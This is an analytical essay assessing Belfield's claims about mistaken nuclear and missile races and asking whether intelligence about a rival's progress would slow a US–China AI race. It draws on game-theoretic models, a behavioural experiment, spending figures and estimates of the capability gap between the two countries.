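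The claim that the Manhattan Project brought the bomb forward by "perhaps a decade" is a guess. In its favor, Belfield notes that Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union all chose not to sprint for the bomb during the war, and that peacetime governments would have found such spending harder to justify. He adds that the Soviets caught up in four years only because they stole so much from the American project. But the American Museum of Natural History's *The Manhattan Project* explains that scientists knew by 1941 roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and that plutonium would split. This knowledge would have outlasted the war, and the Cold War would have given both sides a reason to use it. Some delay seems likely, but Belfield's larger hope depends on how long it would have been. He suggests that countries might have agreed to control the bomb if it had arrived after Stalin's death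 in March 1953, almost eight years later than it did.

Belfield's estimate of five years for missiles is just as uncertain. His timeline includes a failed American test in June 1957, before the first Soviet success, so the United States was already developing ICBMs. The missile gap probably did more to increase the number of ICBMs than to get them invented.

Belfield also says Einstein and Ellsberg called their involvement the greatest mistake of their lives. The passages he quotes from Ellsberg are harsh but do not contain those words, and the Bulletin article extends the claim to Szilárd without quoting him. Einstein did say something close to it. According to the website Madan, the chemist Linus Pauling visited him in 1954 and wrote in his diary that Einstein regretted "one great mistake", signing the letter to Roosevelt. Einstein had no part in the Manhattan Project, because Army intelligence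 refused him clearance in July 1940. In a *Newsweek* interview, which Time dates to 1947, he said he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail.

This conditional regret fits Belfield's argument well, since Einstein had acted on a mistaken belief about Germany. It is weaker evidence that the letter mattered much. The letter's first results were small, and Belfield says in the comments that the United States did little until 1941, when a scientist arrived from Britain to press the case.

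### Objections and replies

Several readers objected in comments under Belfield's essay. One accused him of hindsight bias, arguing that in 1939 nobody could rule out that a murderous regime would get the bomb first, and that the scientists made the right decision given that uncertainty. Belfield agreed and pointed out that the essay already called them "arguably right, ex ante". He considers what people did in 1939–42 and around 1957–59 defensible, but he added that accurate information would have been useful soon afterward, and that the buildup did not stop when that information came in 1944 and 1961. The Bulletin article goes further than the essay and says that the scientists were "surely right" to lead the sprint in 1942.

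This is a large concession, because it means the mistake was failing to check and failing to stop, rather than starting. It is also hard to reconcile with his advice to be highly confident that a rival is sprinting before starting to sprint. The estimates of 1942 show that the atomic scientists were not highly confident of anything about Germany, yet he thinks they acted reasonably.

Another reader complained that two chosen cases cannot show that people generally overestimate their rivals, and that the essay mentions counterexamples only in passing. Belfield accepted that he had not shown a general pattern and that critics could accuse him of picking cases for their outcome. He said he had meant the essay as a cautionary tale, so that someone in a future crisis would think to ask whether the race was real. He also suggested reasons to expect overestimates, such as paranoia and the money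 that arms makers and military services stand to gain from a threat. His essay gives the false bomber gap as another example, along with the Soviet germ weapons program of the 1970s, which grew partly from a mistaken belief that the United States was cheating on the treaty banning such weapons.

The most important counterexample is the first Soviet atomic test, on 29 August 1949, which came about four years before American analysts expected it. The Soviet Union really was working hard on a bomb, and the American error was complacency. The case is a reason not to assume that races are imaginary, but it doesn't weaken the argument for checking whether a rival is racing, since better intelligence would have helped here too. If Belfield is right that espionage made the Soviet bomb possible so soon, the American rush to beat a German program that barely existed also helped create a real competitor.

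A third reader thought people who have put years into a project are unlikely to abandon it even when the race turns out to be false. Belfield agreed that stopping a sprint is probably harder than not starting one.

### An invented example

A simple calculation with invented numbers can explain part of this difficulty. Suppose that a government sprints if the chance that a rival succeeds, multiplied by the resulting loss, exceeds the remaining cost of the project. The loss would be 1,000 units, the whole project costs 100, and finishing it would prevent the loss entirely. The government first estimates the rival's chance at 20%, then lowers the estimate to 2% after getting better intelligence. By the time the government has spent 90 units, the weapon also has a second use, worth 30.

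| Situation | Expected loss avoided | Second use | Remaining cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start, before the news | 20% × 1,000 = 200 | 0 | 100 | Sprint |
| At the start, with the news | 2% × 1,000 = 20 | 0 | 100 | Do not sprint |
| After spending 90, with the news | 2% × 1,000 = 20 | 30 | 10 | Continue |

The same news stops the project at the start but not near the end. Even if the news cut the rival's chance to zero, the second use alone would justify spending the last 10 units. The rule counts only the remaining spending, so money already spent does not affect the decision. When the Strasbourg papers reached Groves, his project was roughly in the position of the bottom row, with the Hanford reactors starting up and Japan as the second use.

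But the rule leaves out the danger from the weapon itself, which still lies ahead however much the government has spent. If that danger counts as a loss of 60 units, the government still sprints before the news, because the benefit of 200 exceeds the 160 units of spending and danger combined. If the news comes near the end, the government should stop, because the remaining spending and the danger total 70 units and the benefit is only 50.

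The size of this danger also determines how sure a government should be before it starts. With no danger, a chance above 10% that the rival will succeed justifies the sprint. The threshold rises to 16% with a danger of 60 and to 80% with a danger of 700. Belfield can therefore defend the scientists of 1939 and demand high confidence before a sprint to AGI without contradicting himself, provided he thinks hurrying AGI would be nearly as bad as losing the race.

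## Would knowing a rival's progress slow an AI race?

Belfield's advice to check whether a rival is sprinting assumes that the answer would help. If a government learns that its rival is doing little, it has less reason to hurry. But it might instead learn that the rival is close behind, and hurry even more.

### Rivals far apart and rivals close together

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models this problem mathematically. Two states compete to develop a powerful and dangerous technology. Each starts with some capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance in the race is its capability minus its safety level. The winner then uses the technology, and the winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would hurt both states equally.

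Decisiveness is how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. When decisiveness is low, luck matters more and a weak state can still win. Enmity is how much a state loses if its rival wins safely. Each state values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 minus the enmity. At an enmity of 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for the state as a disaster.

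If each state knows only its own capability, weak states cut corners on safety because they fear they are behind. When both states' capabilities are public, closely matched states cut corners because a little extra speed could decide the race. If one is far ahead, both are more careful, because the leader can be safe without much risk of losing its lead and the laggard has little hope of catching up.

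The second effect is easiest to calculate when decisiveness is unlimited, so that the better performer surely wins. To overtake, the laggard must cut its safety to just below the leader's safety minus the gap in capability. Winning is then worth as much to the laggard as its remaining safety, while losing is worth the leader's safety multiplied by 1 minus the enmity. These values are equal when the leader's safety equals the capability gap divided by the enmity. If the leader chose any more safety, the laggard would do better by overtaking, so the leader stops at that level, or at 1 if the ratio is above 1.

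| Gap in capability | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.9 | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89% | 67% |
| 0.3 | 67% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% |

A gap of 0.1 means the leader's head start makes up for a tenth of the progress it would lose by being completely safe. With that gap and an enmity of 0.9, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.11. With a gap of 0.9, it can be completely safe and still win.

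Real races involve luck, and the less decisive a performance lead is, the less a state gains by cutting corners. In one simulation by Emery-Xu and colleagues, public knowledge is the more dangerous condition only when decisiveness is above 6, the level at which a performance lead of 0.1 gives about a 65% chance of winning. They expect decisiveness to be low early in a race, when nobody knows what will work, and high near the end. If so, openness would help early on but could do harm later.

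The model cannot represent a mistaken race, because both states start with accurate beliefs about the range of possible capabilities. It also leaves out one-sided knowledge, since either both states learn the gap or neither does, and neither state can stop or stay out of the race. The formula still gives some idea of how a mistake would affect the risk. A leader that was ahead by 0.9 but believed the gap was 0.1 would needlessly accept an 89% chance of disaster, so learning the true gap could only reduce the risk. The opposite mistake can make disaster less likely. Suppose the leader wrongly thinks it is far ahead and chooses full safety, while the laggard knows that the gap is only 0.1. The laggard wins with a safety level just under 0.9, and the chance of disaster is about 10%, compared with 89% if the leader had also known the gap.

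### Watching what a rival does

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied how people behave when they can see a rival's progress. They recruited 338 people online to play companies racing in pairs. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more money right away. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front won a prize but risked a setback that would wipe out all their earnings. The risk grew with the share of Unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

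The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that players' general attitudes to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so, with nearly double the odds in one analysis. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Being ahead made Unsafe choices less likely in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048), but the result was not significant in another (p = 0.113), and the effect was reversed for players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves.

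Every player could see the opponent's choices and position, so the experiment cannot show what people would do without that information. But it suggests that news about how carefully a rival is working could matter at least as much as news about its progress.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adds the option to pause. In its model, each state either pauses or races, and a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. The states' choices depend on how bad they think a catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of winning safely. Two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at nearly all economically relevant work.

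Roussel and colleagues calculate thresholds for two evenly matched states in a winner-take-all race with little technical uncertainty. If a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both states race. If it is more than 8.9 times as bad, both pause whatever the other does. In between, each pauses if it trusts the other to pause, and races if it doesn't. A state with a clear lead of 0.3 pauses in every case, but its rival keeps racing until a catastrophe would be about 3.9 times as bad as a safe win is good. These results assume that both states know the gap between them. Roussel and colleagues suspect that uncertainty about the gap would make a pause easier to sustain, but leave this to future work.

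An agreement to stop also requires each side to find out whether the other has stopped. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that keep advancing a technology despite the risk of a disaster that would ruin both. They note that the companies could also stand for countries. If each company immediately sees the other stop, both stop by a definite point, because whoever stops first knows that the other will follow. If the news travels too slowly, both may continue until the disaster happens. In the paper's numerical example, however, the news would have to take on average 15 times as long to arrive as the disaster for that to happen.

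Distrust is a bigger problem. Suppose each company thinks there is only an 8% chance that its rival would ever stop. Faster news makes it less risky to stop first, but also more tempting to keep going until the rival has visibly stopped. In the same example, an average news delay of about 0.6 to 2.3 times the expected time to disaster makes every outcome a race to ruin, although with a somewhat longer delay the companies could agree to stop together. Better monitoring can therefore make things worse until it shortens the delay to below that range.

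### Signs of a sprint

Belfield suggests that governments could detect an AI sprint by looking for top researchers who stop publishing, tracking computing power and spending, using spies, and studying public sources. Some of these methods show what a rival can do, while others show how hard it is trying or what it wants.

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov tried the first method in 1942. He searched foreign journals for responses to a fission discovery he had helped make, found none, and noticed that the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on the subject. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet effort. He was right about the Americans, as Peierls was right to be reassured by the German physicists who kept publishing and teaching.

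But Flyorov was also lucky with his timing. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, American scientists began hiding their results around 1940, when their government was spending very little on fission. If Flyorov had noticed the silence in early 1941 and inferred a crash program, he would have been wrong. The silence showed that the Americans thought fission had military uses, but not how much they were spending or how far they had got.

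Silence is even harder to interpret in AI, because companies also keep secrets from their competitors. Alvin Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, points out that Chinese companies usually publish detailed papers with their major models, while the leading American models are closed. An analyst in Beijing who reasoned as Flyorov did would therefore suspect an American sprint, while one in Washington would see little sign of a Chinese one. A sudden silence from the Chinese companies would be more informative, but they might have a reason other than a sprint. Tarun Chhabra, who heads national security policy at the AI company Anthropic, expects the Chinese government to worry eventually about releasing models that can be used against its own systems. He said this in the Freeman Spogli Institute's 2026 podcast *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in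 National Security*.

Computing power limits how large an effort can be. Chhabra compared copying American models to stealing a recipe, and said "you still need a kitchen." Large data centers are hard to hide, but the podcast's host mentioned reports that Chinese companies had trained models on smuggled chips and on computers rented in places like Malaysia. A count of the chips in China would miss some of this computing power. It would also be weak evidence of intentions, because companies use the same chips to train new models and to serve customers.

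Spending measures effort more directly. Belfield's yardstick for a sprint is 0.4% of GDP a year, which he put at about $84 billion for the United States. American GDP is now just over $30 trillion, so the same share would be about $125 billion. Caixin Global (2026), reporting on Stanford University's AI Index, puts private American investment in AI at $285.9 billion. Graylin writes that American technology companies have committed over $800 billion a year to AI infrastructure and equipment for 2025–2027. That is about 2.6% of GDP, or more than six times Belfield's yardstick.

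By this measure the United States is already sprinting. But companies are spending most of the money and expect to earn it back from customers, whereas the Manhattan Project was a government project with nothing to sell. The measure therefore no longer distinguishes a national crash program from a commercial boom, and it could mislead a Chinese official who followed Belfield's advice and checked whether America was racing.

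Espionage can reveal intentions, as the Alsos Mission did when it read Weizsäcker's papers, but only if the spies look in the right place. Graylin says that before January 2025 neither the Chinese nor the American government knew much about what the Chinese company DeepSeek had achieved. If he is right, a spy in a Beijing ministry would have missed the most important Chinese AI project of the time. Spying can also speed up a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that spying brought the Soviet bomb forward by a year or two.

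Public sources are most useful for judging capability, because anyone can test a model once a company releases it. Most estimates of the gap between the United States and China are based on public sources.

### How far behind China is

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step before it answers. Anyone could download R1, and it performed about as well as o1, which OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, recalls that hardly anyone had heard of DeepSeek before it wiped $1 trillion off American technology stocks. R1 was good evidence that a Chinese company was close behind, but it did not show that the Chinese state was racing to AGI.

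Most recent estimates put the gap between American and Chinese models at six to nine months. Epoch AI, a research organization that combines many test results into one index, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) reports that Western experts generally say about six months. Chhabra says six to nine, and Sasha Baker, his counterpart at OpenAI, says about six. Both work for companies that want the government to act against Chinese copying, but their figures are close to Epoch's. Graylin estimates only two to three months. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warns that export controls and a crackdown on copying could leave China up to nine months behind.

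Analysts disagree partly because they measure the gap differently. New models arrive in jumps, and a Chinese model rarely gets exactly the same score as an earlier American one. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains that analysts can compare it with the next American model above it, which makes the gap look too short, or the next one below it, which makes the gap look too long. They can also fit trend lines to both countries' scores. Even one organization's figures can be hard to reconcile. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best downloadable models have been four months and eight index points behind the best closed ones. But it also reports that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that pace eight points would take almost seven months.

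Other estimates use percentages, which are harder to interpret. Caixin Global, citing the Stanford index, reports a gap of 2.7%. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence found the gap shrank from 9% in May to 6% in June. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at around 3%. None of these figures measures how long China would need to catch up. If the best models all score close to full marks on a test, a large difference in ability may produce only a small difference in their scores.

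All these comparisons also depend on what companies release. Anthropic initially held back its Mythos model because of its hacking abilities, and OpenAI has tested powerful models before releasing them. If Chinese companies release their best work sooner, comparing public models makes the American lead look smaller than it is.

Chhabra says that Chinese companies train their models on answers from American ones, a practice called distillation, and that without it the American lead might be closer to 18 months. Graylin doubts that copying explains most of China's progress, since China produces about half the world's AI researchers. But to the extent that Chhabra is right, a six-month gap overstates the threat that China will get ahead, because a company can't overtake a rival by copying it, however closely it follows.

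### Whether Beijing wants AGI first

Those who think the race is real have some evidence about China's aims. Chhabra points out that the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, has held a session dedicated to AI, and that Xi Jinping has been clear about AI's strategic importance. Roussel and colleagues mention that the chief executive of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, has announced a roadmap toward superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. Volz and Metz write that both the United States and China see the race as decisive for military, technological and economic power. In *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026), the China scholar Samm Sacks calls the American lead "narrow and fragile."

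Not everyone who agrees that the race is real wants to speed it up. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two "barely controlled" races, one between companies and one between superpowers. He compares the situation with the nuclear competition of the late 1950s and early 1960s and argues for arms control.

Graylin, who worked in the technology industry in China for many years, thinks Washington has misunderstood the competition. He says America is chasing AGI while China is trying to spread useful AI through its factories, hospitals and public services. He sees the Chinese companies as fierce commercial rivals rather than parts of a state plan, and Gul also describes dozens of competing Chinese developers. Graylin argues that the race has no finish line, because the best model is often overtaken and others soon copy any advance. If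 he is right, losing would harm a country less than many in Washington believe, so enmity, as the Emery-Xu model uses the term, should be lower.

Graylin's best evidence about China's intentions concerns chips. After the United States allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, the Chinese government required its companies to get approval before buying them, and by the time he wrote, China had apparently bought none. A government that wanted AGI as soon as possible would probably have bought all it could. But Beijing might also be accepting a delay so that it can build its own chip industry and depend less on America. Graylin acknowledges that the state can direct Chinese companies when it thinks vital interests are at stake.

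There is therefore little evidence that the Chinese state is sprinting to AGI, despite strong evidence of close commercial competition. Alibaba's roadmap shows that a company can aim for superintelligence without a national crash program. Even if Belfield's test correctly showed that Beijing is not sprinting, a Chinese company could still build AGI within months of an American one.
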